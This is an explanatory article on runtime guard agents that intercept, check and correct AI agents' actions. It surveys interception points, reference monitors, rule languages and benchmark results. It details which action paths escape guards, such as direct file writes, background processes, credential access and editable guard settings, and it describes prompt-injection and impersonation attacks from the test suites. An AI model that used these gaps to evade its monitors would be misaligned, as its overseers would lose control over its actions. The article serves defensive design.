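# Runtime guard agents: how they intercept, check and correct other agents' output, and where they fail

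## What is a runtime guard agent?

A runtime guard agent is a program that inspects an AI agent's messages and actions while the agent is working, and can stop or change them before they take effect. Many guards are language models; others are ordinary code or a mixture of the two. Companies that sell them usually call them "guardian agents", while researchers use "guard", "guardrail" or "sentinel".

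### Agents, and how their errors travel

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or messaging other agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as usually having a model that plans and carries out the work, a memory that stores what happened earlier, and tools that connect the model to the outside world. Some tools only fetch information, such as web search, while others change something, for example by sending an email, overwriting a file or paying a bill. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a function and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software executes the request. A guard acts after the model writes the request and before the software executes it.

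Larger jobs often go to several agents at once, each of which takes the others' output as part of its input, so one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a test of how well agents work together, gives an example in which one agent states that the client approved a budget increase, the others build on the statement, and the team spends money that nobody authorised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with a single agent, whose error stays isolated. It adds that agents running on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them poor at correcting one another.

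Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to look for this pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, and an action based on that belief followed. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because no human has yet checked the model's annotations. The sample also excludes runs in which the agents caught their mistake in time.

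A planted error gives a cleaner test. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first agent in a team. In five of the six popular frameworks they tried, every agent ended up repeating or relying on it, even in some teams that included a reviewer. They describe the spread with a model of contagion. Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the probability that agent *j* has adopted the error, and β the probability that reading one such agent is enough to pass it on. An agent that is still free of the error then adopts it in the next round with probability

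1 − ∏ (1 − β*s<sub>j</sub>*),

where the product runs over all the agents whose output it reads. For teams in which agents broadcast to one another, the fitted β was 0.37. One neighbour with the error therefore passes it on with probability 0.37 per round, and three neighbours with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75. A second parameter, δ, is the rate at which agents drop the error again, and its fitted values lay between 0 and 0.025, so the teams hardly corrected themselves at all. The guard that Xie and colleagues propose works on both parameters. It keeps unconfirmed claims from becoming trusted context, which lowers β, and it sends contradicted claims back for correction, which raises δ.

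Not every error spreads this widely. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, fed factual errors to six kinds of agent team answering questions from Wikipedia articles. When the error went into one agent's input, the teams' final accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When it was in the material that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Xie and colleagues measured adoption of a claim rather than wrong final answers, but they also found that an error's position matters a great deal. In one of the frameworks they tested, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole team, while the same error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of it. The case for a guard is therefore strongest where many agents depend on one source.

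### Intercept, detect, correct

A guard works in three steps: interception, detection and correction. First, the software holds a message or tool call at an interception point until the guard has checked it. The guard then compares the item with a reference constraint, which is a fixed standard such as a policy rule, a data schema, a permission table or a trusted record. Where no fixed standard exists, the guard has to rely on a model's judgement. The resulting verdict is to pass, block or correct the item, and the third step happens only if the verdict is to correct it.

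Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this kind in *GuardianAgentBench*. It holds each tool call an agent proposes and reads it together with the agent's plan and the conversation so far. The guard lets sound calls through. If a call is faulty, the guard returns feedback, such as that a required user ID is missing, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. After two failed retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a human, who receives the full history.

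Some guards lack the third verdict. The one in *QuadSentinel* (2025) intercepts every interaction in a team of agents and either allows or denies it. Denying a harmful action prevents it, but the task stays unfinished unless the agent finds another way. Other guards rewrite the message themselves. In an example from *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (2026), an agent reports that a server is online, although a trusted record from two seconds earlier lists it as offline. The guard either blocks the message or rewrites it to mention the conflict and ask the recipient to verify the server's status.

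### An example: the £480 refund

Suppose a shop runs two agents. A billing agent reads customers' complaints and works out what the shop owes them, and a payment agent moves the money. A customer returns an order that cost £48. The billing agent misplaces a decimal point and tells the payment agent to refund £480. The shop's policy caps refunds at £100.

Without a guard, the payment agent has a clear instruction from the agent responsible for amounts, and £480 leaves the account. With a guard between the two agents, the message stops halfway:

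| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| The guard receives | Sender: billing agent. Recipient: payment agent. Action: refund. Amount: £480. Order: the returned one. |
| The guard compares | With the policy: £480 is above the £100 cap. With the order record: £480 is above the £48 that the customer paid. |
| The guard returns | Verdict: correct. To the billing agent: the refund exceeds both the cap and the price paid; check the amount and resend. To the payment agent: nothing. |

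The billing agent looks up the order and resends the message with £48. The guard runs the same two comparisons, both succeed, and the payment agent issues the refund. If the guard had only blocked the first message, the money would have been just as safe, but the customer would still be waiting for the refund.

The two reference constraints catch different errors. If the billing agent had swapped two digits and asked for £84, the policy check would have passed the message, and only the order record would have exposed the mistake. A refund of £48 to a customer who never returned the goods would pass both checks, because neither the cap nor the price shows whether the goods came back. The guard can also flag a correct refund. If the shop also owes this customer £5 for postage, the billing agent is right to ask for £53, but the guard will flag the request if the order record lists only the price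 of the goods.

### False alarms and misses

The flagged £53 refund is a false positive, an acceptable item that the guard wrongly stops. The £48 paid out for goods that never came back is a false negative, or miss. To see how the two rates work, take some invented counts for 1,000 refund messages, of which 50 are faulty:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
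| Acceptable messages | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the guard flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of faulty items that it lets through, here 10 out of 50, or 20%.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common faulty messages are, as well as on these two rates. The guard raised 59 alarms and 19 of them were false. That is about a third, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because acceptable messages are so much more common than faulty ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 messages were faulty and both rates stayed the same, about 20 of 24 alarms would be false. A guard on a reliable agent will therefore intervene mostly on acceptable work.

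Published false positive rates can measure different things. Naik and colleagues report a rate of 0.5%, meaning that of 429 tasks the agent completed without a guard, 2 failed when the guard was added. This is better called a disruption rate. It can be much lower than the share of tool calls that the guard wrongly flags, because an agent may answer a mistaken objection and still finish the task.

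### How a guard differs from other safeguards

Safety training changes the model so that it produces fewer faulty outputs, while a guard leaves the model unchanged. An operator can therefore add a guard to a model that it rents from another company and cannot retrain. If the shop raises its refund cap to £150, someone only has to edit one number in the guard.

Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt also avoids retraining, but it works only if the agent follows them. Naik and colleagues compared such instructions with guards on six models from late 2025. Guards raised all six models' scores, by 2.8 to 7.7 points, whereas instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both powered the guards and graded the results, which may have biased the scores somewhat in the guards' favor.

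*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues for putting the checks in a separate component rather than in each agent, partly because repeating them in every agent uses more resources and protects unevenly. The stronger reason is that a single agent has access only to its own part of the conversation, so it cannot detect a problem that arises from several agents together.

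Logging happens after the action, so a log of the refund case would show the £480 payment only once the money had gone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, therefore treats recording an agent's steps and constraining them at run time as separate functions, though both can use the same analysis. The guard of Xie and colleagues can also replay old logs to find which agent introduced an error, but it changes the outcome only when it runs live. Noticing a problem during the run is not enough either. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, some agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of cases, and no response fully removed the error. This is partly to be expected, since the runs were chosen because they had failed, but the agents typically changed their next action while keeping the belief that had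 caused the problem.

Human approval puts a person at the interception point. In a press release from the technology advisory firm Gartner (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan argued that people cannot keep up with agents that communicate at machine speed. Gartner sells research on the products that would do this work instead, but the point hardly depends on its authority, since someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will not read them all closely. In practice, designers combine human approval with guards. A guard can handle the routine cases and pass the unresolved ones to a person, as the guard in *GuardianAgentBench* does, or take over approvals that users used to give themselves, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

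### Where the idea and the name come from

Guards developed from chatbot content filters, which screen a user's prompt and the model's reply for forbidden material. Once models began to call tools, their actions needed screening too. A filter for forbidden words is not enough for this, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on the task and on who asked for it.

In 2024, researchers began giving this job to other agents. GuardAgent, from that year, monitors another agent's inputs, outputs and actions with code it generates. Another early design added an "Inspector" agent that reviews and corrects messages between agents on a team.

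The commercial label "guardian agent" dates from 2024. That October, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 40% of chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents" to track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions. In a 2025 press release, the firm divided them into reviewers, which check generated content; monitors, which observe actions so that a person or another AI can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions during operation. Only protectors clearly fit the definition of a runtime guard. Monitors are closer to logging, so a buyer of a "guardian agent" has reason to ask whether the product can stop anything.

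Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents on 25 February 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In July the Israeli start-up Sweet Security introduced a feature that halts unauthorised tool calls as they happen. It learns each agent's normal behaviour and treats departures from it as unauthorised, according to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026). In October Microsoft announced "Guardian Agents", which can block an operation, reduce an agent's permissions or require human approval, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents*. Larger security firms, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, were also entering the market through acquisitions, Litan told IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). The same article quotes Gartner's market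 guide, which warns that guardian agents also need independent oversight, including logs that nobody can alter, because they could otherwise introduce errors.

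## Where does a guard stand, and what can it see?

A guard can stop an action only if the action reaches it before taking effect, which depends on where the developer puts the interception points. The refund example had one, between the billing agent and the payment agent, but a task can have at least six places for one.

### Six interception points

The earliest point a guard can check is incoming content, such as the customer's complaint. A guard here can stop a harmful request before the agents start work on it. It cannot catch mistakes the agents have yet to make, like the misplaced decimal point. It can also block a good request along with a bad one. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which one message combined a legitimate research request with a harmful instruction. The guard blocked the whole message, which prevented the harm but left the research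 undone.

Even a check on incoming content can come too late. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, input checks run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have called tools when a check rejects the input. Developers can make the agent wait for the check instead.

A guard on messages between agents can stop an error before a second agent builds on it, as it did with the £480 instruction. But the sender is still working from the error, and any tool it called before writing the message has already run. *AgentLeak* (2026), which tested whether teams of agents keep private data private, found that data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of cases. None of the frameworks tested offered a way to intercept those messages.

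The proposed tool call is the last point at which a guard can prevent an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. A guard there can also compare the exact values in the call with a record.

A guard that checks a tool's result does so after the tool has run. This hardly matters if the tool just fetches information, because the guard can still keep a misleading document from the agent. If the tool made a payment, the guard can only report that the money has been sent.

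When an agent assigns work to a sub-agent, a guard can check that the assignment stays within what the user asked for. When the sub-agent replies, the guard can stop a wrong answer from spreading, but it cannot reverse anything the sub-agent has already done. Checks on ordinary tool calls do not necessarily cover delegation. OpenAI notes that in its toolkit, the model delegates a task by writing what looks like a tool call, but the software routes it separately, skipping the tool checks.

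A guard on the final reply can stop private data or a false statement from reaching the user, but it acts after all the tool calls have run and the agents have read one another's messages. In *AgentLeak*, 41.7% of the violations occurred in messages or stored memory while the final output was clean, so a check on the output alone would have missed them. OpenAI warns that in its toolkit, input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the last, so a developer who adds just those two may unknowingly leave everything in between unchecked.

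### Proxies, hooks and orchestrator checks

A proxy is a separate program on the network path. The agent's software sends its requests to the proxy, which checks them and forwards the acceptable ones. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses a proxy because it can inspect requests without changes to the agent's code.

A proxy can check only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses any action that takes another route. The setup in NVIDIA's *Running Inference with Guardrails* puts the checks between the agent and its language model, so they cover the model's inputs and outputs. A proxy between the agent and its tool servers, usually called a gateway, covers tool calls instead.

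A hook is a place in the agent framework's own code where the framework calls the guard, for example just before it runs a tool. NVIDIA's *LangGraph Integration* describes hooks that check both tool calls and their results, with separate settings for each agent. A hook can give the guard the tool's name, its arguments and the surrounding conversation. But hooks exist only where the framework's developers have put them. The tool checks in OpenAI's toolkit cover functions that the developer has defined but, according to OpenAI, skip the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which are among the most powerful tools an agent can have.

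The developer can also put the guard in the orchestrator, the component that assigns work to agents and passes messages between them. The guard can then compare every message with the roles of its sender and recipient, even when an agent runs on another company's servers, but it cannot inspect what each agent does between messages.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has long had a standard for checks like these: the reference monitor, a component that decides whether a program may access a resource. Anderson (1972) introduced it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the idea to agents and lists three criteria: the monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

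The first criterion, known as complete mediation, rules out a guard that covers tool calls but not shell commands. The second rules out a guard whose settings the guarded agent can edit, as a coding agent can if it has write access to the folder that holds them. The third is a problem for any guard that is itself a language model, because nobody can verify billions of parameters line by line. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* avoids this problem by keeping language models out of the decision. A developer who wants a model's judgement can still have a small piece of ordinary code hold each action until the model approves it. The code can then meet all three criteria, although the model's verdicts may still be wrong.

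Even with a good decision rule, a guard achieves complete mediation only if every action has to pass through it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which defines when a system may release a high-risk action, assumes that the deployment has no other execution paths, so someone has to ensure that it has none.

One way to stop an agent from bypassing its guard is to control the credentials. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the cloud services that an agent might change accept only the credentials of the broker that checks its actions. If the shop's payment provider accepted only the guard's key, the payment agent could not move money without the guard, whatever route it tried. *Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent so that its only connection to the outside runs through a monitor on the host computer. That monitor covers an action however the agent performs it, including undeclared actions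 that a monitor on tool calls would miss.

Human approval can fail in the same way when it depends on the framework's own controls. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five let a developer require approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back only the action waiting for approval, while another action from the same step went ahead. Suppose the payment agent proposes a refund and, in the same step, an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The email goes out while the refund waits for a human, and it can't be recalled if the human rejects the refund.

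The fault occurs only when a model proposes both actions together. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In a more natural test with customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, so it may be rare in everyday use. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every effect until someone has decided. The gate blocked all the violations measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if every effect goes through it.

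### guardscope: how many actions go unchecked?

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured which actions a guard misses. It first listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a tool call sent over the network to a tool server, a direct write to a file, a program the agent starts, and a job it gives the computer's scheduler to run later.

They then defined eight setups and worked out which of the 15 paths each one covers. The setups range from no guard, through gateways and hooks, to a guard in the kernel, the core of the operating system that programs go through to open files, start processes and use the network.

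To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under every setup, taking them from a script rather than a live model. The actions were executed by Pi, an agent harness, which is the software that runs an agent's model and executes its tool calls. The guards included the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and ActPlane, which works in the kernel. Each guard logged what it checked, and an independent sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. An action counted as bypassed if it took effect without reaching the guard.

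| Setup | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the harness plus a gateway | 7 of 15: all the tool calls | 8 of 15: direct network connections, new processes, file writes and access to credentials |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 of 15: all but one of the other actions | 8 of 15: all the tool calls and one network message |

The first setup had two layers of checks, but 53% of the actions still took effect without any guard examining them. The two setups missed almost entirely different actions, so by these counts running both would have covered 14 of the 15, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test this.

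The 53% is a share of a test list, so it is little guide to how often real agents bypass their guards. An agent that only calls tools on a server might have no unchecked actions, while one that runs its own code could have many. The 15 actions also covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. An action counts as checked if it reached the guard, even if the guard's verdict was wrong.

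Analysis of the remaining paths suggests that adding more guards of the same sort will not close the gap. Every setup outside the kernel misses five paths, including background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them ends. Putting a gateway in front of a harness that already checks its tool calls gives the guards more information about those calls but does not reveal any of the five paths.

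A kernel guard could in principle cover nearly all of the paths, but it gets much less information about each action. When an agent reads a file, a hook in the harness can report the tool, its arguments and the conversation, while the kernel's record shows only that some process opened that file. For the shop's refund, a kernel guard could detect a connection to the payment provider but not the amount, so it couldn't check the refund against the £100 cap. The guard also has to separate the agent's activity from that of every other program on the machine. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel.

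### MAS-Guard: checks inside agents and between them

In MAS-Guard, Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle combined two other positions, inside each agent and on the connections between agents. The inner layer requires an agent whose software lets the developer attach hooks. It runs three checks, each with its own prompt to the language model Gemma 4. The first looks for attempts to manipulate the agent in the user's message, and the second looks for planted instructions in the results that tools return. The third checks whether a proposed tool call fits what the user wants, and skips tools that the developer has marked as read-only.

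The outer layer runs in the orchestrator. For each agent, the developer writes a charter that defines its role, the message formats and topics it may accept or send, and its permitted capabilities. A central configuration lists which agents may contact which. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, and a language model judges whether the content of a message fits the charters. For example, a database agent might look up statistics that a notification agent then emails. Code can reject a message sent straight from the database agent to the email service, but a language model has to judge whether a permitted message discloses more than it should.

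Some agents are opaque, perhaps because they belong to another company, and expose only the messages they receive and send. The outer layer can check those messages, but it cannot detect the tools that such an agent uses internally or undo what they have done. If the shop rented its payment agent from an outside supplier, the guard could still stop the instruction to refund £480, but not a wrong payment that the agent decided on by itself.

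Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless ones from six benchmarks, using three models as the guarded agents:

| Agent's model | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Score on harmless tasks, no guard | Score on harmless tasks, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
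| Grok 4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The guard prevented most of the attacks and lowered scores on harmless tasks by 0.5 to 1.6 points. To measure each layer's contribution, Kachuee and colleagues switched the layers off in turn in tests with GPT-5.6 Terra. The inner layer alone cut attack success to 7.8%, while the outer layer alone cut it only to 22.0%. The comparison favors the inner layer, because 54% of the attack cases involved a single agent and so had no messages between agents to check.

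The outer layer mattered much more on the tests with several agents. In ACIArena, a benchmark of attacks that spread through a team, the inner layer alone reduced attack success only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the language model's checks on messages reduced it to 12.0%. In another benchmark, for example, an attacker posing as a director expanded the task of making a quiz for one student into a request for every student's records. The inner layer allowed the request and its format was valid, but the outer layer blocked it because it went beyond what the charter permitted.

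On their own, code checks on routes, formats and capabilities lowered overall attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%, because most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. They are still worth having where a rule must hold every time, because they add almost no overhead.

The results for the outer layer alone also roughly indicate how well MAS-Guard would protect a system of opaque agents. On ACIArena, the outer layer did about as well as the full guard, with 11.1% of attacks succeeding compared with 11.0% for the full guard. On OverThink, where misleading documents make a single agent waste effort, it didn't help, as 34.8% of attacks succeeded with it and 34.5% with no guard. Real opaque agents might be less well protected, because in some of these tests the outer layer could also check traffic between agents and their tools.

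Two features of the tests probably make the guard look better than it would in ordinary use. First, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, and for *AgentLeak* a program filled in exactly which data each case allowed. A company with vaguer charters should expect weaker protection. Second, Kachuee and colleagues counted a tool call as stopped when the guard asked for a user's confirmation, because no user was there to give it, but a real user might approve a harmful action.

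MAS-Guard also departs from complete mediation by letting a message through unchecked if the outer layer has not finished its checks within a time limit, set at 45 seconds in the tests. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead recommends refusing the action when a review times out. Letting the message through keeps the task moving, but an overloaded guard then provides no protection.

### How much history should a guard read?

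A guard also needs enough information to judge the actions that reach it. The guard that wrongly flagged the £53 refund could have let it through if it had read the earlier conversation about postage.

A longer history takes more time and money to process, and it can mislead the guard. It includes the billing agent's reasons for refunding £480, which may sway the guard. Any false or malicious text that an agent has picked up from a document may sway it too.

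*StepShield* (2026) varied how much of an agent's history a language model read before judging whether the agent was misbehaving. The model caught 58% of the misbehaving agents when it read only the current step, 62% when it also read the five steps before, and 60% when it read everything. Its score for catching them early was also best with five steps, and reading the full history raised the delay from 510 to 850 milliseconds. The differences in detection are small, and the longest runs had only 20 steps, so the experiment gives no reason to expect five steps to be best for an agent that works for hours.

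The guards in use differ widely in how much of an agent's session they receive. AgentDoG, a guard model, judges an agent's trajectory as a whole, while the guard in Claude Code's auto mode works from a stripped-down view of the session. OpenAI advises giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

Each check inside MAS-Guard reads a different part of the conversation. The check on the user's message reads only that message, while the check on tool results reads those results and the user's latest request. The check on tool calls reads at most the 16 most recent messages, so it misses an approval the user gave 20 messages ago and may block an action the user wanted.

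The check on tool calls also leaves out the values in the proposed call, because it assesses whether this kind of action suits the task. It would probably pass the £480 refund, since the customer asked for a refund. To catch that mistake, a guard needs the amount in the call and the order record, but not the conversation history.

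## How does a guard check output against written rules?

One line of code can stop the £480 refund by comparing the amount with the £100 cap. It is harder to turn the rest of a company's policy, most of which exists only as prose, into checks that software can run.

### Checks that need no model

A schema lists the fields that a message must contain and the type of value each may hold, so the guard can reject a refund that lacks an order number or gives its amount in words. An allowlist names what is permitted and excludes everything else. The shop's allowlist might let a refund go only to the card that paid for the order. A limit sets the highest value a field may take, such as the £100 cap. The guard can also check a value against a trusted record, such as the price on the order.

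The £480 refund passes the schema and the allowlist because £480 is a valid amount and the money is going to the right card. Only the other two checks stop it. Catching the refund for goods that never came back would require a fifth check that looks for the parcel in the warehouse's returns log.

Coded checks always give the same answer for the same input, and anyone who can read the code can find out why a check stopped a refund, for example. But somebody has to think of each check and write it.

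### AgentSpec: a small language for rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language for such rules. A rule names a trigger, which is the event that activates it; a check, which is one or more conditions; and an enforcement, which is what happens if the conditions hold. One of their examples makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A rule for the refund cap could look like this:

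```
rule @refund_above_cap
trigger
    Refund
check
    amount_above(100)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the payment agent proposes a refund, the software pauses and tests the condition. A £480 refund meets the condition, so a person has to approve or reject it.

AgentSpec offers three other enforcements. `stop` ends the task, and `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer chose in advance. `llm_self_examine` tells the agent's model which rule it was about to break and asks for a new plan. This enforcement comes closest to the "correct" verdict in the refund example.

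If the shop also wants to catch refunds above the price paid, it needs a second rule. Adding a condition under `check` in the existing rule wouldn't work, because AgentSpec enforces a rule only if all its conditions are true. A refund of £84 on the £48 order is above the price but below the cap, so the combined rule would let it through. Each condition stands for a Python function that someone has to write, and a bug in that function won't show in the rule.

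Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. One was a robot agent given household tasks, including dangerous ones such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules stopped it from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions, compared with as many as 79% in a category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented every violation in eight traffic scenarios.

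The results for a coding agent were more mixed. Given 750 risky requests, it tried to run a program for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. But Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. A fixed rule that is wrong about one case tends to be wrong about all similar cases, and these 58 were all of the flagged programs in four categories.

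### GuardAgent: a model writes the check

GuardAgent, which Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, introduced, accepts rules in ordinary language. A language model turns them into code while the guarded agent is at work. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's database agent a question that requires both medication and diagnosis records, and nurses may not read diagnoses. The guard then works as follows:

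1. It receives the access policy, a description of the agent, the nurse's question and a log of what the agent did.
2. It searches its memory for the most similar earlier cases and adds them to the model's prompt as worked examples.
3. The model writes a plan: summarise the policy, identify the user's role, list the databases the agent used, and compare the two.
4. The model turns the plan into Python code. It may call only functions that the developer has supplied, such as one that compares a list of databases with a role's permissions.
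5. The software runs the code. If the code crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. The result is a permission or a denial, with the forbidden databases listed.

In a case like this, a model that judged the request without writing code added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permitted list and granted access. GuardAgent's code compared the lists as written and denied the request.

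Xiang and colleagues built two tests. EICU-AC has 316 requests for intensive-care records from physicians, nurses and administrators, each with access to different data. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks and six rules, for example that a user without a driving licence may not rent a car. With GPT-4 as the model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, hospital records | Accuracy, web actions | Hospital violations with every forbidden item identified |
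|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 judges without code | 97.5% | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

On hospital records, writing code improved accuracy by only about one point over GPT-4's direct judgement. It helped more with identifying exactly what was forbidden, which the agent needs to know to fix its request. When the rules were put in the hospital agent's own prompt, it answered only 3.2% of the permitted requests correctly. With GuardAgent, it answered all of them.

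On the harder web test, GuardAgent flagged no permitted actions but missed 20 of the 100 violations. It did worst on a rule that limited films, music and videos to users in certain countries. Xiang and colleagues say this was because the rule was broad and because the details in long requests kept the model from connecting those requests to the rule.

Both tests suit this method fairly well. Hospital permissions form a table, so once the model has identified the role and the databases, the guard can look up whether access is allowed. The developer's functions also help. When Xiang and colleagues removed both the functions and the examples of checking code, accuracy on hospital records fell to 90.8%. In the hospital test, the log already contained the agent's answer, so the guard could withhold that answer from the user but could not stop the agent from reading the records.

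### ShieldAgent: from a handbook to weighted rules

A company handbook is much less like code than a permission table. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) tried to automate the whole translation into code, starting from documents such as the EU AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab.

First, GPT-4o splits the document into individual policies, recording for each its terms, its scope and where it came from. It then rewrites each policy as a logical rule built from statements that are either true or false. One of GitLab's policies becomes:

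(confidential data AND NOT authorised user) IMPLIES NOT delete data

The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a rule can cover a sequence of actions. The shop could require that the agent either never pays a refund or pays none until the goods have arrived:

(ALWAYS NOT refund) OR (NOT refund UNTIL goods received)

This rule would catch the refund for goods that never came back, provided the guard can find out whether they arrived.

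The first set of rules usually needs revision. GPT-4o splits compound rules, merges duplicates, and rewrites vague rules so that the guard can observe whether each statement is true. To decide which rules to rewrite first, the software measures how closely the statements in each rule resemble statements elsewhere, on the assumption that generic statements are probably vague. Human experts may then review the result.

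ShieldAgent groups the rules by the action they apply to, and Chen and colleagues call each group a circuit. When an agent proposes to delete data, the guard retrieves only the circuit for deletion. It uses search tools, small specialised models and the history of the task to decide which statements are true, and then runs code to test each rule.

A broken rule does not automatically block the action. Because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms, so each rule *r* has a weight *θ<sub>r</sub>*, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. The guard compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts and one in which it refrains. The probability of each world is proportional to

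exp(∑ *θ<sub>r</sub>*),

where the sum runs over the rules that the world satisfies. The guard allows the action if P(act) − P(refrain) is at least a threshold ε, which the operator chooses.

Suppose that refraining breaks no rule, and let *w* be the total weight of the rules that acting would break. Then P(act) = 1/(1 + e<sup>*w*</sup>). The difference is 0 for an action that breaks no rule, about −0.10 for one that breaks a minor rule of weight 0.2, and about −0.76 for one that breaks a rule of weight 2. With ε set at −0.5, the guard would allow the minor violation and block the serious one. These weights are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of the design: the guard can detect a violation and still allow it. That may be sensible for a doubtful rule extracted from a handbook, but a shop would want its £100 cap enforced every time.

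To test the guard, Chen and colleagues collected 3,110 recorded trajectories from six web environments. Half complied with the policies. In the other half, they had manipulated the agent or the web pages to cause a violation. All the guards received the same policies. Averaged over the two kinds of manipulation, the results were:

| Guard | Accuracy | False positive rate | Broken rules identified |
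|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy at once | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o checks every rule separately | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

Checking each rule separately found many more of the broken rules than reading the whole policy at once, but it more than doubled the false positive rate. That would be expected when one mistaken "violated" verdict is enough to flag a trajectory, because each extra rule adds another chance of error. ShieldAgent avoids much of this problem by checking only the relevant rules and weighing the results.

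Chen and colleagues also ran the guards live, with feedback to the agent after each step. The average share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% without a guard to 64% with ShieldAgent, the best result of any guard they tried. More than a third of the completed tasks still broke a policy. So a guard that judges recordings well may still fail to keep an agent within the rules, perhaps because the agent also has to understand the feedback and act on it.

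### AgentTrust and the Open Agent Passport

Two designs from 2026 come with ready-made rules and run the basic check without a language model. They also specify what happens when a check breaks down or no rule applies.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks actions such as shell commands, file changes and network requests against 170 rules. Its verdict is "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", and a warning lets the action proceed. If the guard fails, the verdict is "review", so the action waits for a person or a second policy. The guard also suggests a safer version of some risky commands.

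AgentTrust's accuracy depends heavily on having enough rules. On Yang's 300 test cases, an early version with 22 rules gave the expected verdict 44% of the time, and one with 68 rules did so 94% of the time. But Yang used these cases to develop the rules, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well AgentTrust handles unfamiliar commands. Its accuracy also depends on how commands are worded. On a broader set of 630 cases, the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust missed rose from 6.4% to 15.7% when Yang switched off the step that rewrites unusually written commands in plain form.

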